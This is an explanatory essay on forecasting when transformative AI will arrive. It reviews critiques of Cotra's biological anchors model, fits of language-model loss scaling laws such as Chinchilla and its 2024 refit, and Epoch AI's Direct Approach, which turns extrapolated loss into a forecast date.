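Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on the report, gave figures from chess. With modern software, a programmer could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over 1,000, so hardware looks more important by that measure. But if the target is 2015's standard of play, software looks far more important, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any computer. Gundlach and colleagues later found a similar dependence on the chosen baseline in language models.

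Yudkowsky guessed that transformative AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's median, because he thought the right anchor for training lay somewhere between evolution and a human childhood, and that new methods would move it towards childhood.

Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report doesn't make. In discussing the reply, he said that a large difference between evolution and research doesn't refute the guess that research will need no more computing than evolution did. He conceded that the comparisons were loose and involved a lot of guesswork. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses critics had pointed out but still found the method useful.

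Reading the anchors as upper bounds answers the argument about new methods well, since a better method can only bring the date forward. But if they are upper bounds, the most likely date is earlier than the model's median of 2052, as Yudkowsky believed. Cotra saw reasons to think her estimate was too high and others to think it was too low, and used it as a central estimate.

The bound also holds only if the expensive route works. Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the report could be too optimistic because this route might not work. A developer who can pay for the computing still has to find a way to let the model attempt a task such as scientific research an enormous number of times. Reviewers found the report's treatment of different kinds of task its most contentious part.

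### Growth three times as fast

In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a revision by Tom Davidson, who took most of his training requirements from Cotra. He added a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the research on chips and algorithms speeds up progress in both. He estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. The revision moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

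John Crox compared the growth assumptions with Epoch AI's data in 2025. The comparison, as Astral Codex Ten reports it, comes to this:

| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Crox, from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in the largest training runs | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra and Davidson were close on budgets and chip prices, but they left out the growing length of training runs.

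The date formula gives 12 / log10(3.6) = 21.6 years for Alexander's 12 factors of ten at the slower rate and 12 / log10(10.7) = 11.7 years at the faster rate. Counted from 2020, these periods end in late 2041 and late 2031.

Cotra's median was about ten years later than the slower of these dates. Her model assumed that growth would slow as algorithms and budgets approached their ceilings. At the actual rate, algorithmic gains would have reached the medium-horizon anchor's thousandfold ceiling in 6.3 years, by 2026. Anyone who updates her growth rate therefore has to raise that ceiling as well.

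Cotra warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of programs that label images. They measured how much computing six programs from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, which won a 2012 image-labelling contest. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because many researchers had worked directly on that narrow task, while nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI.

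Her adjustment from 1.7 to 1.3 explains just under a third of the error about algorithms, and the rest was already in the source. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while algorithms improved faster on the hard tasks at the frontier.

The error also reflects how Cotra divided her time. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that she spent most of it on the 2020 requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. Yet her distribution for the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, while a threefold error in yearly growth nearly halves the wait. Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the growth rates instead of distributions. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to a date as early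 as 2030, the date Crox got when he updated Davidson's model.

### A wrong growth rate or an untested bridge?

Alexander's review favours the view that the model was largely sound and that one bad input made its forecast wrong. When Crox corrected the growth rates, the forecast moved to about the date many forecasters now give for human-level AI. But Crox had also lowered the training requirement, because AI could already do some AI research tasks, so the growth rates alone don't explain the new date. Agreement with other forecasters is also weak support for the new date, since human-level AI hasn't arrived and many of them are extrapolating similar trends.

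The 2020 report roughly checked the bridge assumption. Cotra estimated that the models of 2020 were somewhat larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, so if the assumption held, they should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. She found this roughly consistent with what she saw. But there is no common scale for the abilities of a bee and a StarCraft program, and Alexander asked what the two were supposed to be equally impressive at.

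The anchors themselves offer a better test, because effective compute is now growing fast enough to pass them one by one. Starting from GPT-3's 3×10^23 FLOP in 2020, and with constant growth, the dates are:

| Anchor | At 3.6× a year | At 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
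| Evolution | 2051 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, developers passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2024, but economic growth has not risen tenfold. This counts against that anchor, though Cotra gave it only a 5 percent weight and allowed for much higher compute requirements under it.

It is too early to reject the short-horizon anchor, because effective compute won't reach its median until about 2027, according to the table. Alexander says we can already rule it out, since AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and is now working on tasks that take hours. But Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples in training, not the length of the tasks a trained model can do. If models that learned mostly from short examples can do hours of work, that supports her suggestion that skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones, and makes the anchors that require less compute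 more plausible.

Cotra's video game example comes closest to a direct test because it gives an estimate, 2×10^25 FLOP, for a particular ability. Grok 4's training run used about 25 times as much compute, but its developers didn't train it on a long series of unfamiliar, hour-long games, so we can't use it to judge whether her estimate was right.

The later dates in the table are less certain because budgets can't keep growing at the present rate indefinitely. But if effective compute reaches 10^41 FLOP and AI still hasn't transformed the economy, slow growth in compute can't be the reason. Cotra gave that outcome a probability of about 10 percent.

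## What the loss scaling laws measured

Cotra based her formula for the number of training examples on experiments with networks far smaller than the one she had in mind. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI published a more direct measurement of how the loss of language models varies with training compute. Other researchers have since changed both the equation relating the two and its constants.

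### Power laws without a floor

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that loss follows a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in scale cuts it by the same percentage. Writing L for loss, N for parameters, D for tokens and C for training FLOP, they fitted three equations, each for the case where the other factors don't hold the model back:

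- L = (8.8×10^13 / N)^0.076, so ten times the parameters cuts the loss by 16 percent.
- L = (5.4×10^13 / D)^0.095, so ten times the data cuts it by 20 percent.
- L = (2.7×10^28 / C)^0.050, so ten times the compute cuts it by 11 percent.

The compute equation held over eight orders of magnitude. The network's shape hardly affected the loss, which moved by only a few percent when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. As the models improved on text like their training data, they also improved on other text, such as books and Wikipedia, where their loss stayed higher by a roughly constant amount.

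These equations have no constant term, so they predict that the loss will eventually fall to zero, which is impossible because even a perfect predictor can't always predict which word a writer will choose next. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their equations would contradict each other well before then. They had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. With data growing so slowly, the compute equation eventually predicts a lower loss than the data equation allows. The two cross at about 9×10^23 FLOP and a loss of about 1.7 nats per token, though the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that 1.7 nats might be roughly the entropy of language, meaning the uncertainty about the next token that no predictor can remove.

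"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" described the crossing point as many orders of magnitude away. Within about two years, DeepMind had trained a model with two thirds of the compute at that point.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text.

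The best model size and the best amount of data grew with compute at about the same rate. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with OpenAI partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it as training proceeds. OpenAI had used the same fixed schedule for short and long runs, which made the short runs look worse than they could have been. The new result also nearly removes the contradiction in OpenAI's equations. If data grows as the square root of compute, the loss in the data equation falls as C^−0.048, almost the same as the C^−0.050 in the compute equation.

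DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The experiments implied that a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters would have made better use of the same compute, 5.76×10^23 FLOP, which was about 190 times the largest of the nine compute budgets tested. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text, but the researchers warned that some test passages might have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set.

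Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single equation to the final losses of their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss in nats per token, for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model. A sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
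- B/D^β is the extra loss from finite training data, with B and β playing the same parts.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla itself, the sum is:

- model term: 406.4 / (7×10^10)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.083
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4×10^12)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Only the last two terms can shrink, and together they come to 0.25 nats, or 13 percent of the loss. At a loss of 1.94, the model gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent, as a geometric average over the text. An infinitely large model trained on infinite data would give it 18 percent.

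For Gopher, the same equation gives a model term of 0.052 and a data term of 0.251, for a total loss of 1.99 including the irreducible loss. Gopher had more parameters than it needed and was trained on far too little text. If developers split compute (C) optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss shrinks as C^−0.154, so halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

### The 2024 refit

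Forecasters have often used these constants, but the published values were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered DeepMind's data from a chart. Each dot's position gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. The paper left out five models trained on very little data for their size and fitted the equation to the other 240.

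| Constant | Published | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The errors had two causes. The Chinchilla paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. Its fitting program also stopped before it found the best constants, because it averaged the fitting errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The early stop explained the paper's suspiciously narrow margins of error, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead researchers, confirmed the mistake.

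The published constants also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with the Chinchilla paper's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* checked a different weakness.

The model sizes in the original paper can be interpreted in three ways that differ by up to 15.2 percent, but the 2025 analysis found that the choice barely changes the constants or the 20-to-1 ratio.

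The refit hardly changes the predicted loss of Chinchilla, but it divides that loss up differently:

| Part of Chinchilla's loss | Published constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Model term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Reducible share | 13% | 8% |

The difference matters more at larger scales. For a run the size of Grok 4's, 5×10^26 FLOP, with compute divided optimally, the published constants predict a loss of about 1.78. The refit, which used largely the same runs, predicts 1.86 and implies that loss cannot fall below 1.82 at any scale.

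### Predictions made in advance

OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's loss shortly after training began, without using any results from that run, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its researchers fitted the equation L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They measured loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which they had kept out of the training data. On the published chart, GPT-4's loss falls on the fitted curve.

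This is strong evidence that the curve can hold over a long extrapolation, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI published the prediction only after training the model, gave no figure for the error, and kept the model's size and training compute secret.

The Marin project, which develops models in the open, has since run a better-documented test. It trained a series of models called Delphi and registered a forecast of the largest model's loss before training it. That model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, using 10^23 FLOP. According to marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one of the smaller models, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss.

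A percentage error in total loss can make a forecast look more accurate than it is, because most of the loss stays the same as compute grows. But a 0.2 percent error on a loss of 2 nats is only 0.004 nats. The published Chinchilla equation predicts that a 300-fold increase in compute ending at 10^23 FLOP would lower the loss by about 0.44 nats, so that error would be about 1 percent of the improvement.

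### How this differs from a price curve

To fit a loss scaling law, researchers train models of different sizes on different amounts of data, keep the training method the same, and measure the loss. They can also repeat a run to measure how much the loss varies by chance, which Kaplan and colleagues put at about 0.02 nats. Kurzweil fitted his curve to the prices and speeds of machines that manufacturers had already built, so he couldn't test what difference more spending on computers would have made.

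A developer can test a loss forecast as soon as the next training run ends, then correct the equation. Forecasts from price curves are also testable, but nobody could check Kurzweil's 2005 projection for 2023 until 18 years later.

Unlike a price, loss measures how well an AI system performs a task, though only the task of predicting text. The scaling law equation contains no dates, so a forecaster still needs the trends in chip prices and spending.

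### New equations and changing exponents

Chinchilla's equation assumes that more data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one, because N and D appear in separate terms. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) proposed an alternative called Farseer and reported a significantly better fit. *Skaling* (2026) tested an equation that links the effects of model size and data. When fitted to a full grid of runs from the Farseer experiments, the new equation and Chinchilla's did about equally well on predictions far outside the fitted range, with errors of 2.32 and 2.46. When they were fitted to a sparser set of runs, the new equation's error was 1.57 and Chinchilla's was 9.82.

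Many developers now train all their models at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, such as 20 to 1, which can also undermine a fit. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that this makes the constants hard to recover. If D is always 20 times N, and α and β are nearly equal, the model term and the data term shrink at nearly the same rate as scale increases. The fitting program can then attribute more of the loss to one term and less to the other and still match the data almost as well. Such a fit may predict the loss of larger models well at the same ratio but fail at other ratios.

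Estimates of the exponent for compute also differ. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 0.050. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted one set of runs in several ways. The exponent was 0.044 without an irreducible loss and 0.065 with one. An equation that allows the slope to change gave 0.115 for small runs and 0.032 for large ones, so figures near 0.05 in other papers may be averages over two phases. Hoffmann and colleagues had also seen curvature. They fitted straight lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs and got different predictions from each, but they left the curvature out of their equation.

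Some of this disagreement comes from the irreducible loss, the floor that a loss curve approaches. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that omitting it from a fit can make an exponent look less than half its true size. A curve approaching the floor flattens on a logarithmic chart, so a forecaster may mistake the floor for a falling exponent, or the reverse, and the two have very different consequences for larger runs.

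A theory of where the exponents come from would help to settle this. Kaplan and colleagues said that they had no such theory, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust their equations. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still called the reason for the power law unclear. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes an explanation for the exponent that relates loss to the amount of training data. It measures how fast the next token becomes easier to predict with more preceding text, and how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. It then calculates the exponent from those two rates without fitting any other parameters.

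*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) questions whether the data explains the exponent. It argues that the statistics of language predict a value between 0.14 and 0.19, which matches the early part of training. Later in training the exponent is closer to one third, which is nearer to the 0.28 in the Chinchilla paper. It attributes the steeper slope to how a network turns its internal scores into probabilities once its predictions become confident. A developer who switches to different text should expect a different curve if the exponent depends on the text, but less of a change if it comes from the training process, in which case a change of method may matter more.

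*On the origin of neural scaling laws* describes models trained to predict the next step of a random walk, which moves from point to point by chance. These models improved along power laws that fit nearly as well as those for language, and sometimes better. A loss curve that closely fits a power law therefore doesn't show that a model is learning anything like human reasoning.

### Limits of data

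The Chinchilla recipe requires a great deal of text. Using their first method, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need 216 trillion. Their fitted equation, with its faulty constants, gave 1,400 trillion for the larger model.

If the supply of text stops growing, the data term stops shrinking and adds a fixed amount to the minimum loss. With 1.4 trillion tokens and an infinitely large model, the published equation gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.163, or about 1.85. Spending more compute on a larger model can't reduce the loss below that.

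The Chinchilla equation doesn't cover training on the same text more than once. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises what Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023: up to about four passes through the data are nearly as good as new text, further passes help noticeably until about the sixteenth, and the benefit ends at around 40. In equations that account for repetition, each repeat adds less than the one before, so the effective amount of data approaches a ceiling, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains.

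Too much repetition can even make models worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes experiments with only 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. After enough passes, models with 300 million parameters began to memorise the text, and their loss on new text rose. Making the models ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1. In the 2023 equation, loss falls with every pass, but Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the equation after removing most of the runs in which loss rose.

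The four-pass rule may also fail for the models that matter most to forecasters. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extrapolates from its equation that the rule holds only for models of around three billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio. The recommended number of passes falls for larger models and for those trained on more tokens per parameter. A forecaster who extends a loss curve by many orders of magnitude therefore also assumes that developers will find new text, make useful synthetic text, or learn to get more out of the text they have.

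### What irreducible loss means

In theory E has a precise meaning. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out the identity behind it:

loss = entropy of the next token, given the preceding text + the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones

The gap is zero for a perfect predictor, so its loss equals the entropy. If half of all writers would continue a sentence with "tea" and half with "coffee", the best possible loss on that token is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The entropy depends on how much preceding text the model can see, since an earlier page may reveal that the character hates coffee.

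In practice, researchers estimate E by fitting an equation to training runs. Nobody has trained a model whose loss reaches E, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve they choose and on which runs they include. For the Chinchilla data, E was 1.69 in the original paper and 1.82 in the refit. It rose to 1.89 when Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back.

Other equations don't need a large floor. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted both Chinchilla's equation and Farseer to models trained on computer programs, and got a substantial floor with Chinchilla's but one close to zero with Farseer. The paper defends the lower figure by arguing that a long enough passage is unique, so only one token ever follows it, leaving no uncertainty. That holds for a fixed collection of text, but a different author could continue the same passage differently, so the argument doesn't show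 that new text is perfectly predictable.

Measuring the entropy of language separately would settle the matter, but *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that such estimates converge extremely slowly as the text gets longer. Researchers mostly extrapolate from models instead. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts the floor at 0.593 bits per byte of text, where the best released model it tested, Kimi-K2-Base, scored 0.638. On that estimate, only 7 percent of the model's loss is reducible. The paper also repeats its analysis with the floor set at about 0.638, which would leave Kimi-K2-Base with essentially no reducible loss.

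This uncertainty matters a great deal when turning loss into a date, because a forecaster needs to know how far a model is from perfect prediction. That distance is the model's loss minus E, a small difference between two larger numbers. For Chinchilla, raising E by less than 8 percent cut the distance by more than a third.

### How far the curve reaches

The GPT-4 prediction extended a curve by a factor of 10,000 in compute, and the Delphi forecast extended one by a factor of 300. Reaching Cotra's medium-horizon anchor of 3×10^34 FLOP would take 60 million times the compute of Grok 4's training run. No experiment shows that the curve breaks within that range, but nobody has tested it there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which covers deep learning theory, describes a scaling law as a "local empirical model" because the slope can differ between ranges of experiments.

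The constants also depend on the text used. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that theirs vary with how a developer divides text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. Loss also varies with the kind of text. Chinchilla's was 0.337 bits per byte on computer code and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their experiments on ordinary web pages and on code, they again found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. This is a rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and it doesn't give the loss on either kind of text.

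The equations also cover only one stage of training. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict text, then trained it further on human judgements of its answers. The scaling law predicted the loss at the end of the first stage. A developer can make a model more useful by improving the second stage, without changing that loss.

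## Epoch AI's Direct Approach: a date from extrapolated loss

A scaling law can predict that a larger model will have a loss of 1.80 instead of 1.85, but not what the model will be able to do. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a way to identify the loss that corresponds to human-level work. They ask how much of a model's writing an expert would have to read before being confident that no human wrote it. If the expert would need to read more than the length of a scientific paper, they treat the model as at least as competent as the scientists it imitates. Epoch AI calls this the Direct Approach because it extrapolates a measure of the models' performance instead of starting from the brain, as Cotra did.

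### Loss as evidence

A hypothetical judge reads a text one token at a time and knows exactly how likely a human would be to write each token, and how likely the model would be. The judge starts with even odds that the author is human. If a human would have written the next token with probability 0.02 and the model with probability 0.01, those odds double. The judge adds up the logarithms of these probability ratios and stops once the total reaches a chosen level of confidence. No other method reaches the same reliability with fewer tokens on average.

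If a human did write the text, the average logarithm per token equals the model's loss minus the entropy of human writing. That is the reducible loss, provided that the irreducible loss in the scaling law really is the entropy. Reducible loss is therefore the amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge, and the number of tokens the judge needs follows from it:

- For 90 percent confidence the odds must reach 9 to 1, so the logarithms must add up to ln 9, or 2.20.
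- One time in ten the judge reaches the wrong answer and stops at −2.20. The average at stopping is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats.
- The expected number of tokens is 1.76 / reducible loss.

Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.25 nats per token by the published constants, so an ideal judge would need only about seven tokens to tell its output from human text. For a model with half the reducible loss, the judge would need twice as many.

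The derivation assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text and that one long sample is representative of all the others. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language isn't like this, because a word can depend on something many pages earlier, but they consider these assumptions a useful approximation.

### The slowdown factor

No human knows the exact probability of every word, so human judges need more text than the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge reaches the same conclusions more slowly, by a constant slowdown factor. With a factor of 10, the human would need ten times as many tokens. So would a judge who noticed only a tenth of the evidence but used it perfectly.

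Nobody had measured this factor for expert readers, so Epoch AI polled its own staff. The median estimate was 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of 290. Epoch AI calls the factor perhaps the most subjective input in the model. At the median, Chinchilla could write about 380 tokens before an expert was 90 percent sure that a machine had written them.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed replacing the poll with an experiment. Volunteers would uncover a text word by word, stop when they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a model had written it, and earn rewards for being both quick and well calibrated. Researchers would then compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the ideal judge's number. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, pointed out that calculating the ideal judge's answer exactly requires the probability that a human would write a given phrase,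 which is hard to estimate because many possible phrases appear nowhere in any collection of text. Liu suggested having people tell two language models apart instead, since the probabilities for both are known.

Liu also roughly estimated the slowdown from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players saw perhaps 30 to 50 tokens from their partner and guessed correctly 60 to 70 percent of the time, which works out at 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. By the Chinchilla equation, an ideal judge should get about 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4. Dividing 0.14 by the players' rate gives a slowdown of 5 to 14, well below the poll's median. The estimate is based on how people behaved, but it is weak because the game used several different AIs, the players weren't experts, and Liu had to guess GPT-4's training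 compute.

### Why fooling the judge would be enough

The Direct Approach assumes that a model is competent at a task if its work can't be distinguished from human work. If a model wrote worse science than people do, an expert could use its mistakes to identify it. If programmers couldn't tell a model's long software projects from human ones, even by checking whether the code compiles and runs, it would be hard to deny that the model can program. Alan Turing relied on the same idea when he proposed his imitation game in 1950.

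An AI doesn't have to be indistinguishable from people to match them at a task. A program can play Go better than any person and still be easy to recognise by its strange moves. An AI might likewise do excellent research in a style no scientist would use, after much less training than it would need to imitate scientists. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore present their result as an upper bound on the compute required. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* adds that AI might transform society by some route other than automating science, which is another reason to treat the result as a bound.

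The argument is strongest when the expert judge misses nothing, but the forecast uses a slowdown of 53, which is equivalent to ignoring 98 percent of the evidence. This does no harm if the judge misses only slight differences in how often the model uses certain words, since they have little to do with competence. But if the judge also misses subtle errors of reasoning, the model could pass as an expert and still be a poor scientist. A more careful judge would catch those errors but would have a lower slowdown factor, which would raise the compute requirement. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to have tools and unlimited time, which makes the bridge assumption more plausible and a high slowdown factor less plausible.

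A scientific paper also reports things that happened outside the text. A model could convincingly describe an experiment that never happened, and a reader might have to repeat the experiment to find out. The method treats writing the paper as a stand-in for the whole job, including choosing the question and collecting the data.

### From a paper's length to FLOP

Epoch AI used the length of a scientific paper as a guide to how much text a model should have to write while fooling an expert. The average paper has 8.4 pages, which at 500 words per page and 0.75 words per token comes to 5,600 tokens. The staff poll gave an 80 percent interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The middle of that interval on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers.

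With that length and a slowdown of 53, the expert must still be undecided after 21,000 tokens:

- Evidence the expert needs: 53 × 1.76 = 93 nats
- Highest reducible loss allowed: 93 / 21,000 = 0.0044 nats per token

The Chinchilla equation then gives the compute. If a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the published constants reduce to one term, where C is training FLOP:

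reducible loss = 1,071 / C^0.1535

Setting this equal to 0.0044 gives C = (1,071 / 0.0044)^(1/0.1535), or about 10^35 FLOP. With the constants from the 2024 refit, the expression becomes 2,709 / C^0.178 and the requirement falls to about 3×10^32 FLOP, roughly 400 times less. The table gives the results for other lengths, with the slowdown kept at 53.

| Text the model must sustain | Reducible loss allowed | FLOP, published constants | FLOP, refit |
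|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 0.047 | 3×10^28 | 5×10^26 |
| 5,600 tokens (one average paper) | 0.017 | 2×10^31 | 2×10^29 |
| 21,000 tokens | 0.0044 | 10^35 | 3×10^32 |
| 222,000 tokens | 0.0004 | 5×10^41 | 10^38 |

The refit lowers the compute requirement because, with its constants, the reducible loss shrinks faster as compute grows. Convergence Analysis found a similar effect when it put both sets of constants into a version of Epoch AI's code with somewhat different inputs. Correcting the mistake in fitting one equation lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044.

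The refit's lowest figure in the table is about the size of Grok 4's training run. A model trained at that scale should therefore be able to write about 2,000 tokens before a typical expert identifies it, which somebody could check today.

The larger runs in the table need enormous amounts of text. The optimal run for 21,000 tokens would use about 5×10^18 training tokens with the published constants and about 2×10^16 with the refit. Even the smaller figure is about 16,000 times the number DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

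An error in the irreducible loss would matter even more. The method requires a model to come within 0.0044 nats of perfect prediction, but the two fits give values for the irreducible loss that differ by 0.13 nats. The true entropy of human writing could be lower than the fitted value, because this kind of model may miss some pattern however large it gets. If the gap were only 0.01 nats, an expert with a slowdown of 53 would identify even an infinitely large model after about 9,300 tokens, and no amount of compute would extend that to 21,000.

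Liu compared the Chinchilla floor, about 0.54 bits per character, with other estimates of the entropy of English, most of which are close to 0.8. Those estimates come from people guessing or betting on the next letter and from programs compressing text. Nearly all of them are upper bounds, and the texts differ, so they can't determine the floor to within a hundredth of a nat.

### Thirteen orders of magnitude

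Reducible loss falls so slowly with compute that a small change in the required length greatly changes the FLOP needed. If the required length is ten times as long, reducible loss must fall to a tenth. That takes 10^(1/0.1535), or about three million, times as much compute with the published constants, and about 400,000 times as much with the refit.

The poll's 80 percent interval for text length spans a factor of 111, which corresponds to about 13 orders of magnitude in compute, or 11 to 12 with the refit. The slowdown factor adds uncertainty because a judge who is ten times slower lowers the compute requirement by as much as a text ten times longer raises it. If the two inputs vary independently, the 80 percent interval for compute spans about 18 orders of magnitude before Epoch AI's later adjustments.

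Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's model because its training requirement spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Their own 80 percent interval isn't much narrower, even though it leaves out the tails. They argue that their uncertainty is easier to reduce, because researchers can measure a slowdown factor but can't rerun evolution. They also suggest applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where the compute that programs needed to play well is known.

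Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computing speed covers only four orders of magnitude, compared with 13 for the Direct Approach's threshold. Using measured loss has therefore not made the threshold more certain than the one Moravec and Kurzweil were trying to estimate. The Direct Approach can still give a narrower range of dates, because effective compute grows much faster than the computing that $1,000 buys. Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and would cover the 13 orders of magnitude in 13 years. AI chips have been improving by 49 percent a year per dollar, a rate at which Carlsmith's four orders would take 23 years. The 13-year figure holds only if companies can keep raising their training budgets at the present rate throughout.

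Liu used nearly the same threshold to argue that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI. With a slowdown of 10 and a paper of 4,000 words, training would require about two billion times GPT-4's compute, or 4×10^34 FLOP. Liu put the cost of GPT-4 at $10 million, so the new model would cost about 200 years of world output. Liu multiplied today's cost, whereas Epoch AI projected that such a run would become affordable. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI will need something more, such as better data or a better design. Epoch AI's model counts such improvements as algorithmic progress.

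### Two adjustments to the threshold

Epoch AI changed the distribution of compute requirements in two ways before using it to calculate dates.

One adjustment accounts for the absence of transformative AI by 2023, when the largest training run had used about 10^25 FLOP. The original distribution gave a noticeable probability to requirements below that level. Epoch AI assumed that the chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year rises smoothly with compute, then updated on eight years without success at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. Deleting the part of the distribution below 10^25 would have left a jump from zero to a high value just above it, even though a run of that size failing to produce transformative AI is also evidence against slightly larger requirements.

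The other adjustment brings the upper bound closer to a best guess. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if the present kind of language model remained dominant. It therefore multiplied each requirement's distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, a number that is also a judgement. A requirement of 10^35, for example, becomes about 10^32, which is nearly a thousand times smaller.

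These steps bring the worked example close to the published forecast. At 10.7-fold growth per year, compute rises from 10^25 FLOP in 2023 to 10^32 FLOP in about seven years, which gives 2030.

### From 2036 to 2029

The model's median date has moved several times.

| Version | Median | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Default inputs in 2023 | 2036 | 70% |
| Interactive model, as Convergence Analysis reported it in 2024 | 2033 | |
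| Epoch AI's revised figures | 2029 | 85% |

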